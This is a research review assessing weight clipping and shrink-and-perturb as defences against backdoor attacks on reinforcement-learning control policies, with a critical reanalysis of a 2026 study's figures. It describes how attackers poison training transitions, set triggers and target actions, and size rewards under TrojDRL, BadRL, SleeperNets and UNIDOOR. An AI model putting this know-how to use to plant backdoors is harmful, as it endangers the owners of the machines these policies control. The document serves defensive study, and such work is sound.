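# Weight clipping and shrink-and-perturb as defences against backdoors in control policies, and their cost in task performance

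## Backdoors in control policies and the two changes to the weights

A control policy is the part of a machine's software that decides what the machine does next, such as how hard to turn a joint or whether to fire an engine. It is often a neural network, commonly trained by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and learns to favour the actions that led to higher rewards. A backdoor is a hidden association, trained into the policy, between a trigger and an action chosen by an attacker. The trigger is a set value that the attacker writes into the policy's input. Without the trigger, the policy works as usual, so ordinary testing finds nothing wrong.

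During training, weight clipping and shrink-and-perturb both change a network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Researchers devised both methods to keep networks able to learn, not for security. In *Angel or Demon*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how these and five related techniques affect backdoor attacks on nine simulated control tasks. Whether the two methods protect a policy, and how much they reduce its ordinary performance, depends heavily on when the attacker acts and how one measures success.

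### How a policy learns

For example, in Lunar Lander, a small simulator used as a standard test problem, the policy has to land a spacecraft on a pad. The Farama Foundation's reference page, *Lunar Lander*, defines the state (what the policy observes at one instant) as eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one each for angle and angular velocity, and two that record whether each leg touches the ground. The four actions are to do nothing or to fire the left, main or right engine. The reward for a step rises as the lander nears the pad and slows down, and falls as it tilts. Each frame of main-engine fire subtracts 0.3 points. A safe landing adds 100 points and a crash subtracts 100. An episode, meaning one flight from start to finish, counts as a solution if it totals at least 200 points.

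The policy network that Ma and colleagues train for this task is tiny by current standards, with three layers and a hidden size of 64. It takes eight numbers as input and outputs a score for each of the four actions, and the program converts these scores into probabilities. For simulated robots, whose actions are continuous, the network instead outputs a torque for each joint.

Training runs in a loop. The policy flies, and the program stores every step as a transition: the state, the action and the reward. After a batch of steps, the learning algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions followed by more reward become more likely in similar states, and the policy flies again with the new weights. The main experiments in the 2026 study use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm that discourages large changes to the policy in a single update. PPO has a "clipped" objective,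 but that clipping applies to the quantity being optimised and does not limit the size of the weights. The policy learns only from the stored transitions, so anyone who can alter them can alter what it learns. The data also keep changing during training, because the policy visits different states as it improves.

### How a backdoor gets in

An attacker plants a backdoor by altering a small share of the transitions so that the state contains the trigger and the reward is high if the action was the one the attacker wants, called the target action. The learning algorithm treats this reward like any other and makes the target action more likely whenever the trigger is present. An attacker without access to the stored data can get the same effect by occasionally disturbing a sensor and raising the reward when the policy responds with the target action. Ma and colleagues capped the altered share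 at 0.4 per cent.

In one Lunar Lander attack in the study, the trigger sets the lander's angle to 3.14, and the target action is to fire the main engine. An angle of 3.14 radians means the craft is upside down, and it was the largest angle the state allowed in older versions of the simulator. A policy that flies well rarely encounters this angle, so the backdoor seldom interferes with normal flying. Other triggers are much less convenient for the attacker. One sets a leg's contact reading to 0, with firing the right engine as the target action, but that sensor reads 0 throughout a normal descent. The trigger therefore leaves most states unchanged, and a policy can hardly obey it and also fly properly. Averages over many triggers combine both kinds of case.

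On Lunar Lander, the backdoored policy in the study averaged 244.13 points per episode with no trigger. When the researchers held the backdoor active, so that the policy fired the main engine continuously, the average fell to −882.97. A policy that acts at random scores −175.10. Crashing instead of landing safely accounts for only 200 of the roughly 1,127 points lost, so most of the fall must come from the step-by-step scoring of distance, speed, tilt and fuel. *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, reported nearly the same fall, from 238.46 to −859.24. On Pendulum, where the policy has to swing a weight upright and hold it there, the triggered policy in the 2026 study did slightly better than random play even though it was stuck on one action, scoring −1379 against −1410.

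*BehaviorGuard* (2026) classes triggers like these as instant, because a single altered state is enough. It also describes sequential triggers, which unfold over several steps and which the 2026 experiment does not include. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) demonstrates an attack outside simulation, using printable triggers on a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot.

### Measuring the attack and the policy

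An attacker has two aims, which *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) calls success and stealth. The policy should do what the attacker wants in triggered states, and it should otherwise perform about as well as one that nobody has tampered with. Ma and colleagues give each aim a number between 0 and 1. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered steps on which the policy takes the target action:

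$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{N_o}\sum_{i=1}^{N_o}\mathbf{1}\left[\pi(F_s(s_i,\delta_i))=F_a(\delta_i)\right]$$

Here π is the policy, $s_i$ a state and $\delta_i$ a trigger. $F_s$ writes the trigger into the state, $F_a(\delta_i)$ is the target action that goes with that trigger, and $N_o$ is the number of times a trigger appeared. The bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A torque almost never equals its target exactly, so in continuous tasks a match means landing close enough:

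$$\lVert \pi(F_s(s_i,\delta_i))-F_a(\delta_i)\rVert\le\epsilon$$

The tolerance ε is 0.1 for Bipedal Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, and 0.05 for the other tasks.

The same rate can mean different things in different tasks. In a task with four actions, a policy with no backdoor that picked at random would match the target at a rate of 0.25. A random torque would fall within 0.05 of its target far less often, especially where the target fixes the torque on every joint. The rate also does not measure harm, because it only counts matching actions, and one wrong engine burn close to the ground may matter more than twenty at altitude.

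Benign task performance (BTP) is the score without a trigger, rescaled so that tasks with very different rewards become comparable:

$$\text{BTP}=\text{clip}\left(\frac{1}{N_e}\sum_{i=1}^{N_e}\frac{G_i-B_l}{B_u-B_l},\;0,\;1\right)$$

$G_i$ is the total reward in episode i, $N_e$ the number of episodes, $B_l$ the expected return of a random policy and $B_u$ a target score for the task. The clip sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. For Lunar Lander, $B_l$ is about −175. If $B_u$ is 200, the score that counts as a solution, an average of 100 points gives (100 + 175) / (200 + 175), or 0.73, and an average of 244 gives 1.12, which the clip reduces to 1. A policy could therefore drop from 244 points to 204 and still score 1, so this scale does not show small losses in a strong policy.

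An attacker wants a high attack success rate, because otherwise the backdoor does not work, and high benign performance, because poor performance may lead the owner to reject or investigate the policy. Ma and colleagues argued in the *UNIDOOR* paper that neither number has much practical meaning alone, and they combined the two in a harmonic mean, which is high only if both are. This score is a poor guide to a defence, because a defender wants a low attack success rate and high benign performance. Damage to the policy's ordinary skill lowers the score, as damage to the backdoor does, so a policy that can no longer land would look well defended. The 2026 study reports the two numbers separately, but it also counts a fall in benign performance as a weakening of the attack, even though that fall harms the policy's owner.

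### Weight clipping

Plasticity loss is the gradual decline, over long training, in a neural network's ability to learn anything new. Researchers developed weight clipping to prevent it, and originally developed shrink-and-perturb to prevent a closely related failure in networks that keep training as new data arrive.

Elsayed, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning*, start from the observation that many such failures go together with growing weights. A large weight is hard to change, since a training step of a given size moves it by a smaller fraction of its value. Their remedy is a hard limit, tied to the range from which each layer's weights came at the start:

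1. For each layer, choose an initialisation bound s and draw the starting weights evenly from [−s, s]. A common choice is s = 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to each unit in the layer.
2. Make an ordinary training update.
3. Reset any weight above κs to κs and any weight below −κs to −κs. Do the same with the biases, the constants that each unit adds to its input.
4. Return to step 2.

The constant κ sets the width of the permitted range, and Elsayed and colleagues give 2 as an example. With that value, a layer with 64 inputs has s = 1/8 and a permitted range from −0.25 to 0.25. Weight clipping leaves weights inside the range unchanged, unlike weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. It also differs from gradient clipping, which limits the size of an update but still allows the weights to grow.

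Ma and colleagues use a simpler version that clips weights to a predefined range. Their networks start from orthogonal initialisation, which does not draw weights evenly from an interval, so there is no s to multiply. They tested bounds from 0.1 to 0.5. Their results for a bound of 0.2 match their main results, which suggests that the main experiments used ±0.2.

A limit of this size does not make a backdoor impossible, because the clipped network can still respond strongly to a trigger. The hidden units in these networks use the tanh function, whose output lies between −1 and 1. With 64 of them feeding each action score through weights of at most 0.2, a score can still reach 12.8 in either direction. An action that scores 10 points higher than another is about 22,000 times as probable. The effect of clipping on a backdoor depends on which weights carry the backdoor and on whether further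 training can rebuild the link between trigger and action within the limit.

### Shrink-and-perturb

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, were looking at image classifiers that must take in new data without starting over. A classifier that had trained on half of an image collection and then continued on all of it reached 51.7 per cent accuracy on unseen images, against 56.2 per cent for one that started afresh on the whole collection. Their answer was to keep the old weights in a weakened form. Each time new data arrived, they multiplied every weight by a factor λ between 0 and 1 and added a little random noise. Zaidi, Berariu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Re-initialization Work?*, write the method in the form that matches its use in the backdoor study, with freshly initialised weights as the noise:

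$$\theta\leftarrow\lambda\theta+\gamma\theta_{\text{init}}$$

Shrink-and-perturb trains as usual for an interval, draws a new set of starting weights $\theta_{\text{init}}$, replaces the current weights $\theta$ with the mixture $\lambda\theta + \gamma\theta_{\text{init}}$, and continues training. Zaidi and colleagues settled on $\lambda = 0.4$ and $\gamma = 0.1$.

The table shows the result of applying each method once to the same four invented weights. A layer with 64 inputs might have weights like these after an ordinary training update. Clipping uses the range ±0.25, and shrink-and-perturb uses λ = 0.4 and γ = 0.1.

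| Weight after the update | After clipping | Fresh random weight | After shrink-and-perturb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.030 |
| −0.18 | −0.18 | −0.05 | 0.4 × (−0.18) + 0.1 × (−0.05) = −0.077 |
| 0.31 | 0.25 | −0.08 | 0.4 × 0.31 + 0.1 × (−0.08) = 0.116 |
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.362 |

Clipping leaves the two small weights unchanged and makes the two large ones equal, although one had been almost three times the other. Any network behaviour that depended on that difference is lost. Shrink-and-perturb changes all four weights but roughly keeps their proportions, so the largest is still about three times the second largest.

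Shrinking the weights can preserve much of what a network has learned. Ash and Adams show that in a simple network with ReLU units (which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into zero) and no biases, multiplying every weight by λ rescales all the output scores by a common factor. The top-scoring answer stays the same, but the network's confidence in it falls. This argument applies only partly to control policies. Tanh units do not scale in this way, and where the output is a torque rather than a set of scores to rank, shrinking it changes the action.

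Shrinking compounds when repeated, while clipping a second time with no training in between changes nothing. Five applications of shrinking at λ = 0.4 leave about 1 per cent of the original weight. A factor this strong suits a few resets, with long training between them for the network to recover. Ma and colleagues describe their version as a mild compression that accompanies each network update, which implies a factor much closer to 1. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also favours a soft, continual variant over occasional interventions. "Shrink-and-perturb" therefore covers anything from small, continual changes to the weights to a near-restart, and a result for one strength need not hold for another.

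### When the attacker acts and when the weights change

In the scenario of *PNAct* (2025), a user who needs a policy may pay someone else to train it, or may download a trained one and either deploy it directly or train it a little further first. These routes expose the user to a backdoor at different points, and weight clipping and shrink-and-perturb serve a different purpose at each.

In from-scratch injection, the attacker tampers with the transitions while the owner first trains the policy, so the network learns the landing task and the backdoor together. If the training code includes it, clipping affects both from the beginning.

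In post-training injection, the attacker starts from a finished policy. Ma and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a released policy, trains it further with altered transitions and republishes it. They count repackaging by third parties and tampering by the original provider as examples of the same threat. The policy can already land, so the attacker has to add the backdoor to weights it uses for landing. An intervention in this setting runs during the attacker's training, so it has an effect only if the attacker leaves it on.

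In post-hoc cleaning, a defender receives a suspect policy after any backdoor is already in place and alters it, hoping to remove the backdoor without ruining the rest of the policy. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that looks for backdoors in a trained policy and removes them without knowledge of the attack or access to the original training. A user who trains a downloaded policy further before deployment may be doing some cleaning without knowing it.

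The 2026 experiment covers from-scratch and post-training injection. Apart from comparison runs with no attacker and no backdoor, it tested weight clipping and shrink-and-perturb while the attacker was still active, so more altered transitions arrived after each change to the weights and could rebuild the backdoor. A defender who clips a suspect policy and then trains it on clean transitions adds no altered data that could do this. If the defender clips the policy without training it further, the policy also has no chance to recover its ordinary skill. The attack success rate measured during injection could therefore be higher or lower than the rate after cleaning, and the study has no cleaning runs to show which.

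## What the interventions cost when there is no attacker

Weight clipping and shrink-and-perturb both change weights that a policy needs for its ordinary task, so either could lower its score even if nobody has tampered with the training. A drop in score under attack is therefore hard to interpret without a measurement of the same method when there is no attack. In most earlier tests on clean data, the two methods helped, but those tests used image classifiers or policies that had to keep learning for a very long time, and their settings differed from those in the backdoor study.

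### Shrink-and-perturb and the warm start

Ash and Adams wanted to save computing time for users such as a company that receives new data every day and would rather continue training yesterday's network (a warm start) than start again from random weights. In their comparison, the warm-started classifier fitted its training images as well as the fresh one but did worse on images it had not seen.

The gap of 4.5 percentage points came from a ResNet, a type of image network, trained with plain gradient descent on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. With Adam, the optimiser that Ma and colleagues also use, the ResNet reached 74.4 per cent after a warm start and 78.0 from random weights. The network most like a control policy in these tests had three layers and tanh units. Trained with Adam on CIFAR-10, it reached 36.1 per cent after a warm start and 39.4 from random weights. On SVHN,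 a set of photographs of house numbers, it reached 69.4 per cent after a warm start and 76.7 from random weights.

Different learning rates and batch sizes could close the gap, but only when the network largely forgot its first round of training, and it then took as long to train as a new one. In a test that added 1,000 images at a time, shrink-and-perturb matched the accuracy of retraining from scratch in much less time by shrinking the weights to 60 per cent and adding a little noise before each round. Ash and Adams attribute the gain to a better balance between old and new data. A warm-started network is already confident about the old images, so the new ones dominate its updates. Shrinking the weights reduces that confidence, so the old images influence the updates again.

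They also measured how much shrinking a trained network tolerates. The ResNet, which has layers that rescale its internal signals, lost accuracy only under extreme shrinking. A plain ReLU network with biases began to lose accuracy when λ fell below 0.6. These results may not hold for tanh networks.

Zaidi and colleagues found that accuracy dropped suddenly after each application of shrink-and-perturb and then recovered quickly, so the measured loss depends on how soon afterwards one tests the network. The lasting effect depended on what else the training included. With no other protection against overfitting, shrink-and-perturb raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.8 to 88.8 per cent. With carefully tuned training, accuracy was 94.7 per cent with shrink-and-perturb and 95.0 per cent without it.

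### Weight clipping in long training

Elsayed and colleagues ran a variant of the warm-start experiment, training a ResNet on one half of CIFAR-10 and then on the other. Clipping the weights once, between the two stages, removed the gap in accuracy on unseen images. Clipping after every update improved accuracy in both stages. The results are averages over ten runs.

That single clip is a close precedent for altering a finished network and then training it further on clean data, but its limit was very loose. Its best setting was κ = 20, the widest tried, which allows weights up to twenty times the bound of the starting range and so affects only extreme weights.

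Their reinforcement-learning experiment is closer to the backdoor study. They trained PPO policies with two hidden layers of 64 tanh units on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In several of these tasks, ordinary PPO's performance rose and then gradually fell, a failure known as policy collapse. With clipping, the policies kept improving. Each result is an average over 30 runs.

Measurements during training suggest why. Without clipping, the policy changed more and more with each round of updates, although PPO is designed to limit these changes. The weights also grew, and more of the tanh units became saturated, with outputs that stayed close to −1 or 1. A saturated unit barely responds to small changes in its input, so it learns very slowly. Clipping kept the policy changes small and reduced the size of the weights and the share of saturated units.

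These results show a benefit where PPO would otherwise fail, but they give little evidence of the cost where PPO works well, because Elsayed and colleagues plotted only the tasks in which collapse occurred. They also chose the clipping range that gave the best returns, usually κ = 3. With their usual initialisation, κ = 3 allows weights up to 0.375 in a layer with 64 inputs, and up to about 1.06 in a first layer with eight inputs, as in Lunar Lander. The backdoor study apparently used a limit of 0.2 for every layer.

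A tight limit on the weights may also restrict what a network can represent. Elsayed and colleagues expected this to do little harm in very large networks, because their weights need to move only slightly during training, but left the question to future work. The policies in the backdoor study are small, so this expectation applies least to them.

### Later benchmarks

Most later work on PPO has tested shrink-and-perturb but not clipping. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which Ash co-wrote, reports tests in a small grid maze over ten rounds of training. Between rounds, the researchers either shuffled the policy's input or replaced the mazes. Ordinary PPO got worse from round to round, and shrink-and-perturb reduced the decline. Plasticity injection, a remedy that adds a fresh output layer, did worse than ordinary PPO.

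In that study, the best setting for shrink-and-perturb mixed old weights and fresh random ones in equal parts when it was applied between rounds, but the fresh share was only one millionth when it was applied after every training step. At that rate, shrinking alone would need about 700,000 steps to halve a weight.

*Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on a foraging task in which the values of two kinds of mushroom changed every 250,000 steps. Ordinary PPO deteriorated badly over the run, and shrink-and-perturb prevented most of the decline. It did not significantly improve DQN, another common algorithm, which had declined only slightly. Both findings are based on 30 runs. They fit the pattern in the image experiments, where shrink-and-perturb helped most when ordinary training was going wrong.

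*Plasticine* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts more than 13 remedies for plasticity loss into shared code so that researchers can compare them under equal conditions. The 2026 version offers shrink-and-perturb both at intervals and after every step, but does not include weight clipping. It reports PPO results for a changing video game and a simulated walker as learning curves, without a table of final scores. Most of the evidence for clipping in PPO therefore still comes from experiments by the people who proposed it.

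Results outside PPO are mixed. *Ratatouille* (2025) describes a robot-navigation policy that learns by imitation. Every 50,000 training steps, its developers replaced the weights with a mixture of 70 per cent old weights and 30 per cent fresh random values, and the policy then steered significantly better. In *SingularClip* (2026), networks trained with shrink-and-perturb on long sequences of classification tasks either got worse or stopped improving early. The paper proposes limiting how strongly each layer as a whole can amplify its input, instead of limiting individual weights.

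The type of action may matter too. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an earlier study of plasticity loss in PPO covered only discrete actions, such as moving left or right. The foraging task also has discrete actions, but five of the nine tasks in the backdoor study, including all three robot tasks, have continuous ones.

### Clean training in the 2026 study

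Ma and colleagues trained policies on their own tasks with each intervention and no altered transitions to measure the loss in task performance. The table gives the mean benign task performance over the nine tasks, with its standard deviation.

| Intervention | Benign task performance | Difference from none |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.989 ± 0.032 | – |
| Shrink-and-perturb | 0.991 ± 0.025 | +0.002 |
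| Weight clipping | 0.982 ± 0.070 | −0.007 |

Both differences are much smaller than the spread between results, but an average can hide a larger loss in a single task. If clipping had affected only one of the nine tasks, a fall of 0.063 in that task would produce the same average. The standard deviation is about twice as large with clipping as without it, which would fit a loss concentrated in a few tasks or runs. The maximum score is also 1, which left little room for any improvement to appear.

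Ma and colleagues had not expected any gain in these runs. Performance fell more when interventions were combined, dropping to 0.895 with all seven active.

Clipping caused only a small loss in performance even though the limit is tight. Ma and colleagues start from orthogonal weights scaled by √2, which gives a layer of 64 units with 64 inputs a typical weight of √(2/64), or about 0.18. A limit of 0.2 would reduce roughly a quarter of those weights in magnitude at the first update. The loss was presumably small because the policies had all of training to find a solution within the limit.

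These clean runs all used PPO. Ma and colleagues also tried two other algorithms, but tested neither clipping nor shrink-and-perturb with them.

### The missing clean run

Unlike a policy trained from scratch, a policy that has finished training has already found a solution, and some of its weights may lie outside the clipping limit. Ma and colleagues report that finished policies had much larger weights than policies trained from scratch, and that clipping cut more of them at each update. This implies that the finished policies had trained without clipping, and that clipping started only when the attack began.

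The matching control would be to continue training a finished policy on clean transitions with clipping switched on. The study and its appendices report neither this run nor one that continues clean training without an intervention.

| Starting point | Transitions | Result without intervention | Result with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Clean | Reported | Reported |
| Random weights | Altered | Reported | Reported |
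| Finished policy | Clean | Missing | Missing |
| Finished policy | Altered | Reported | Reported |

The missing results matter because Ma and colleagues attribute the losses in benign performance under attack mainly to the way the interventions interact with the backdoor. To test that, one has to subtract what the intervention costs on clean data. With P for benign task performance, the part of the loss that depends on the attack is:

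$$\left(P_{\text{altered}}^{\text{none}}-P_{\text{altered}}^{\text{clip}}\right)-\left(P_{\text{clean}}^{\text{none}}-P_{\text{clean}}^{\text{clip}}\right)$$

For from-scratch injection, the second bracket is 0.989 − 0.982, or 0.007. An average loss well above that suggests an interaction with the attack. For post-training injection, the second bracket is unknown. Using the from-scratch figure would mean assuming that clipping harms a finished policy no more than one trained under the limit.

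In published results for post-training injection, clipping reduced benign performance by about 20 per cent on average, but these results do not show how much of that loss would occur without an attack. Suppose that clipping lowers a finished policy's score by 0.20 during an attack. If it also lowered the score by 0.20 in clean training, the attack would explain none of the loss, and an owner who used clipping would lose the full 0.20 even with no attacker. If the clean loss were 0.02, most of the loss would appear only when someone tried to insert a backdoor.

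Further training can change a policy's performance even without an intervention, so it is not a neutral baseline either. The MuJoCo experiments showed that PPO can lose performance through long training alone, while a policy that has not yet reached its best might improve. With shrink-and-perturb, the result could also depend on how long the policy had to recover after the last shrink-and-perturb step.

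Results under SleeperNets, one of the four attack methods in the study, are indirect evidence that clipping alone does not badly damage finished policies in the classic control tasks or the two physics tasks, Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker. Finished policies with clipping still scored 0.988 on the classic control tasks and 1.000 on the physics tasks under that attack. Their losses under the other three attacks are therefore probably due in large part to the attacks. There is no similar evidence for the simulated robots, where clipping was associated with lower benign performance under all four attacks.

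## The 2026 experiment and its headline result

Ma and colleagues conducted 9,024 training runs in which an attacker tried to implant a backdoor, with either one plasticity intervention active or none. They report that in post-training injection, weight clipping lowered the attack success rate by 17.46 per cent and benign task performance by 20.19 per cent on average. Both percentages are relative changes, and the paper's tables imply a smaller drop in benign performance than the one reported.

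### Tasks, triggers and runs

The number of runs is the product of five choices:

$$2\text{ stages}\times 8\text{ settings}\times 47\text{ backdoor tasks}\times 4\text{ attacks}\times 3\text{ seeds}=9{,}024$$

The stages are from-scratch and post-training injection. The settings are no intervention and seven interventions, one at a time. Besides clipping and shrink-and-perturb, the seven include:

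- weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero
- spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly a layer can amplify its input
- layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each layer
- ReDo, which periodically resets the least active units
- sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an optimiser that looks for regions where small changes to the weights barely alter the loss.

A seed fixes the random numbers in a run, so using three seeds means running each combination three times. Another 5,640 runs tested five ways of combining the interventions.

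The nine control tasks fall into three families. In the classic tasks, the policy balances a pole on a cart (CartPole), swings up a two-part arm (Acrobot), gets a weak car up a hill (MountainCar) or swings up a pendulum. The physics tasks are Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker. The robot tasks use a one-legged hopper, an arm that reaches for a target and a two-legged runner called Half Cheetah.

| Family | Control tasks | Backdoor tasks | Runs per intervention and stage |
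|---|---|---|---|
| Classic control | 4 | 26 | 312 |
| Physics control | 2 | 12 | 144 |
| Simulated robots | 3 | 9 | 108 |
| Total | 9 | 47 | 564 |

A backdoor task is one control task plus the triggers and target actions that the attacker wants to implant. In CartPole, for example, one trigger sets the cart's position to −4.8, and the target action is to push the cart right. Of the 47 backdoor tasks, 27 have a single trigger. The other 20 have two to four triggers, each usually with a different target action. CartPole and Lunar Lander have nine backdoor tasks each, while each robot has only three, so the evidence on each robot comes from far fewer triggers.

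All of these runs used PPO and small policy networks, with three layers for tasks with discrete actions and four for continuous ones. The Lunar Lander network has about 5,000 weights and biases. The original tests of two of the attacks, TrojDRL and BadRL, used Atari video games, where the policy receives images instead of a short list of numbers.

The cap of 0.4 per cent on altered transitions is higher than earlier attacks needed. It would allow 4,000 altered transitions in a run of a million steps. TrojDRL needed as little as 0.025 per cent of the training data in its original tests, and BadRL about 0.003 per cent. However, those percentages applied to much longer runs, and TrojDRL's 0.025 per cent was 20,000 states out of 80 million.

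### How the four attacks set the reward

The four attacks differ mainly in how large a reward they give for the target action. In *UNIDOOR*, Ma and colleagues found that a larger reward generally raises attack success and lowers benign performance. If the reward is too small, the policy may not learn a working backdoor, and if it is too large, the backdoor can dominate training. The right size varies by task.

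*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019), the oldest of the four, gives the policy a fixed reward in triggered states, +1 for the target action and −1 for any other.

*BadRL*, by Cui, Han and colleagues, sets the altered rewards to the smallest positive reward that the task offers, so that they stand out less.

In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea proved that a fixed reward can fail when another action leads to enough reward later on. Their attack compensates by calculating the reward after each episode, using an estimate of that future reward.

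UNIDOOR adjusts the reward during training. It monitors both benign performance and attack success, and changes the reward when either falls behind expectations.

The attacks in the 2026 study differ from the original versions. Ma and colleagues removed the part of BadRL that tunes the trigger, so that all four attacks used the same triggers. They also let every attack alter some of the recorded actions, because a policy with continuous actions may almost never produce the target action by chance. SleeperNets originally changed only states and rewards, and Rathbun and colleagues argue that altering actions is unnecessary and makes an attack easier to detect.

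These changes make the comparison fairer, but the results do not show each attack at its best. In its original tests, BadRL used trigger tuning and reached a success rate of 100 per cent in all four Atari games. In the 2026 study, without that tuning, it had the lowest average success rate of the four attacks in post-training injection. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the missing tuning may partly explain the lower rate.

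### Who does what in post-training injection

In the post-training scenario, the policy's provider can build in an intervention, which stays active while the attacker trains the released policy further. Nobody cleans the policy afterwards, so the published results are for the policy as the attacker leaves it.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker could switch clipping off, but argue that an attacker who wants to preserve benign performance has a reason to keep the provider's settings.

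The experiment also seems to depart from this scenario for clipping, because the finished policies had apparently been trained without it. If a policy had learned its task under the weight limit from the start, its weights would not be cut suddenly when the attack began, and it might lose less benign performance during the attack.

### The average effect of clipping

The paper reports an average for each family of tasks, and its headline figure for attack success follows from these if every control task counts equally. The weights are then 4 for classic control, 2 for physics control and 3 for robots:

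$$\text{ASR}_{\text{none}}=\frac{4(0.736)+2(0.234)+3(0.178)}{9}=0.438$$

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{clip}}=\frac{4(0.604)+2(0.276)+3(0.096)}{9}=0.362$$

The average attack success rate fell from 0.438 to 0.362, or by 17.5 per cent, which agrees with the published 17.46 per cent apart from rounding. The absolute fall was 0.077, so clipping prevented the target action on about one triggered step in 13. The backdoor still worked on more than a third of triggered steps, and although the average fell, attack success rose on the physics tasks.

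The same calculation for benign performance gives a different result from the published one:

$$\text{BTP}_{\text{none}}=\frac{4(1.000)+2(1.000)+3(0.745)}{9}=0.915$$

$$\text{BTP}_{\text{clip}}=\frac{4(0.871)+2(0.873)+3(0.544)}{9}=0.762$$

This is a fall of 16.7 per cent, not the published 20.19. Dividing the loss by the lower value, 0.762, instead of the starting value gives 20.0 per cent, which is close to that figure. For layer normalisation, Ma and colleagues report a benign loss of 11.93 per cent. The family averages also give a closer match when the loss is divided by the lower value (12.0 per cent) than by the starting value (10.7 per cent). The researchers may have divided by the wrong number in both cases, though the paper does not include the calculation.

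Other weightings change the result only slightly. If each of the 47 backdoor tasks counted equally, clipping would lower attack success by 15.6 per cent and benign performance by 15.0 per cent.

A more important conflict is between the paper's main table and a second table, which breaks down the robot results by task for policies without any intervention. The three robots in the second table average 0.454 in benign performance under TrojDRL and 0.488 under BadRL, but the family averages in the main table are 0.722 and 0.833. With the lower baselines, the average benign loss from clipping would shrink from 16.7 to 11.7 per cent, while the fall in attack success would change only from 17.5 to 16.3 per cent. The published percentage for attack success fits the main table, so the numbers below come from that table.

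Of the seven interventions, clipping lowered both averages the most in post-training injection. SAM was the only one that raised them. Clipping had much less effect in from-scratch injection.

### Shrink-and-perturb and the results by attack

The paper gives no headline percentage for shrink-and-perturb. By the same calculation, the method reduced the average attack success rate in post-training injection from 0.438 without an intervention to 0.402, and benign performance from 0.915 to 0.839, a fall of about 8 per cent in each. With the lower robot baselines from the second table, the fall in benign performance would be about 3 per cent.

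The next table splits the averages by attack, again with equal weight for each control task.

| Attack | Attack success: none | Clipping | Shrink-and-perturb | Benign performance: none | Clipping | Shrink-and-perturb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 0.488 | 0.444 | 0.512 | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.821 |
| BadRL | 0.373 | 0.272 | 0.348 | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.849 |
| SleeperNets | 0.388 | 0.332 | 0.358 | 0.902 | 0.850 | 0.860 |
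| UNIDOOR | 0.504 | 0.399 | 0.391 | 0.905 | 0.726 | 0.825 |

The SleeperNets baseline depends on a physics result that appears as 0.109 in one table of the paper and 0.149 in another. This report uses 0.149, which is consistent with the family average.

Clipping lowered the average success of all four attacks, by between 9 per cent (TrojDRL) and 27 per cent (BadRL). Shrink-and-perturb was less consistent. It reduced UNIDOOR's success by 22 per cent, slightly more than clipping did and with less loss of benign performance, but TrojDRL's success rose by 0.024. That rise could easily be chance, given three seeds per combination and large differences between tasks. Even so, shrink-and-perturb's 8 per cent average reduction is due in large part to its effect on UNIDOOR.

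It is also unclear which version of shrink-and-perturb the study tested. Ma and colleagues apply it "upon each network update" when they describe their design, but write that it acts "periodically" when they explain the results. They call the scaling factor "a small scalar" in the first passage and the effect "mild compression" in the second, without giving the factor's value.

The interval between applications makes a large difference. If each application multiplies the weights by 0.999 and training does not restore them, shrinking at every update would leave 37 per cent of the original weight after 1,000 updates, while shrinking at every hundredth update would leave 99 per cent. The paper does not make clear which schedule the runs followed, so a developer could not reproduce the 8 per cent result from the text alone.

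### Two meanings of "mitigation"

Ma and colleagues conclude that every intervention except SAM mitigates backdoor attacks to some degree. They count a drop in either attack success or benign performance as mitigation, because poor performance makes an attack less stealthy, but the policy's user benefits only from the drop in attack success.

The researchers tested five clipping limits between 0.1 and 0.5 against TrojDRL on the physics tasks. Without clipping, the attack success rate was 0.184 and benign performance was 1.000. With clipping, attack success rose to between 0.238 and 0.311, and benign performance fell to between 0.832 and 0.909. The paper concludes that clipping "stably mitigates DRL backdoor attacks" (DRL stands for deep reinforcement learning), but in this test the clipped policy obeyed the trigger more often and performed its task less well.

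A fall in benign performance protects the user only if someone notices it and rejects the policy. This could happen if the provider had published a score for the original policy and the user tested the republished copy against that score. A user with no score for comparison would run a worse policy that still had a backdoor.

The experiment did not include a clean run, in which a finished policy is trained further with clipping but without an attack. That is the only way to tell whether clipping alone lowers the policy's score. If it does, users would expect a lower score from any policy trained further with clipping. A backdoored policy with the same low score would then look normal, and the attacker would have lost no stealth.

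In a summary for general readers, Ma and colleagues write that most of the interventions provide "a slight shield against attacks". Clipping lowered attack success by 0.077, but it also lowered benign performance by 0.153. Shrink-and-perturb lowered them by 0.036 and 0.076 respectively. The two scales measure different things, so these falls cannot be compared directly. But the user loses performance every time the policy runs, and benefits from the lower attack success only if an attacker activates the trigger.

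## Results on classic and physics control tasks

In post-training injection, clipping made backdoors less successful on the four classic tasks but more successful on the two physics tasks. It lowered benign performance by about 13 per cent in both families. Shrink-and-perturb left benign performance at 1.000 throughout but had little effect on the backdoors.

### Classic tasks

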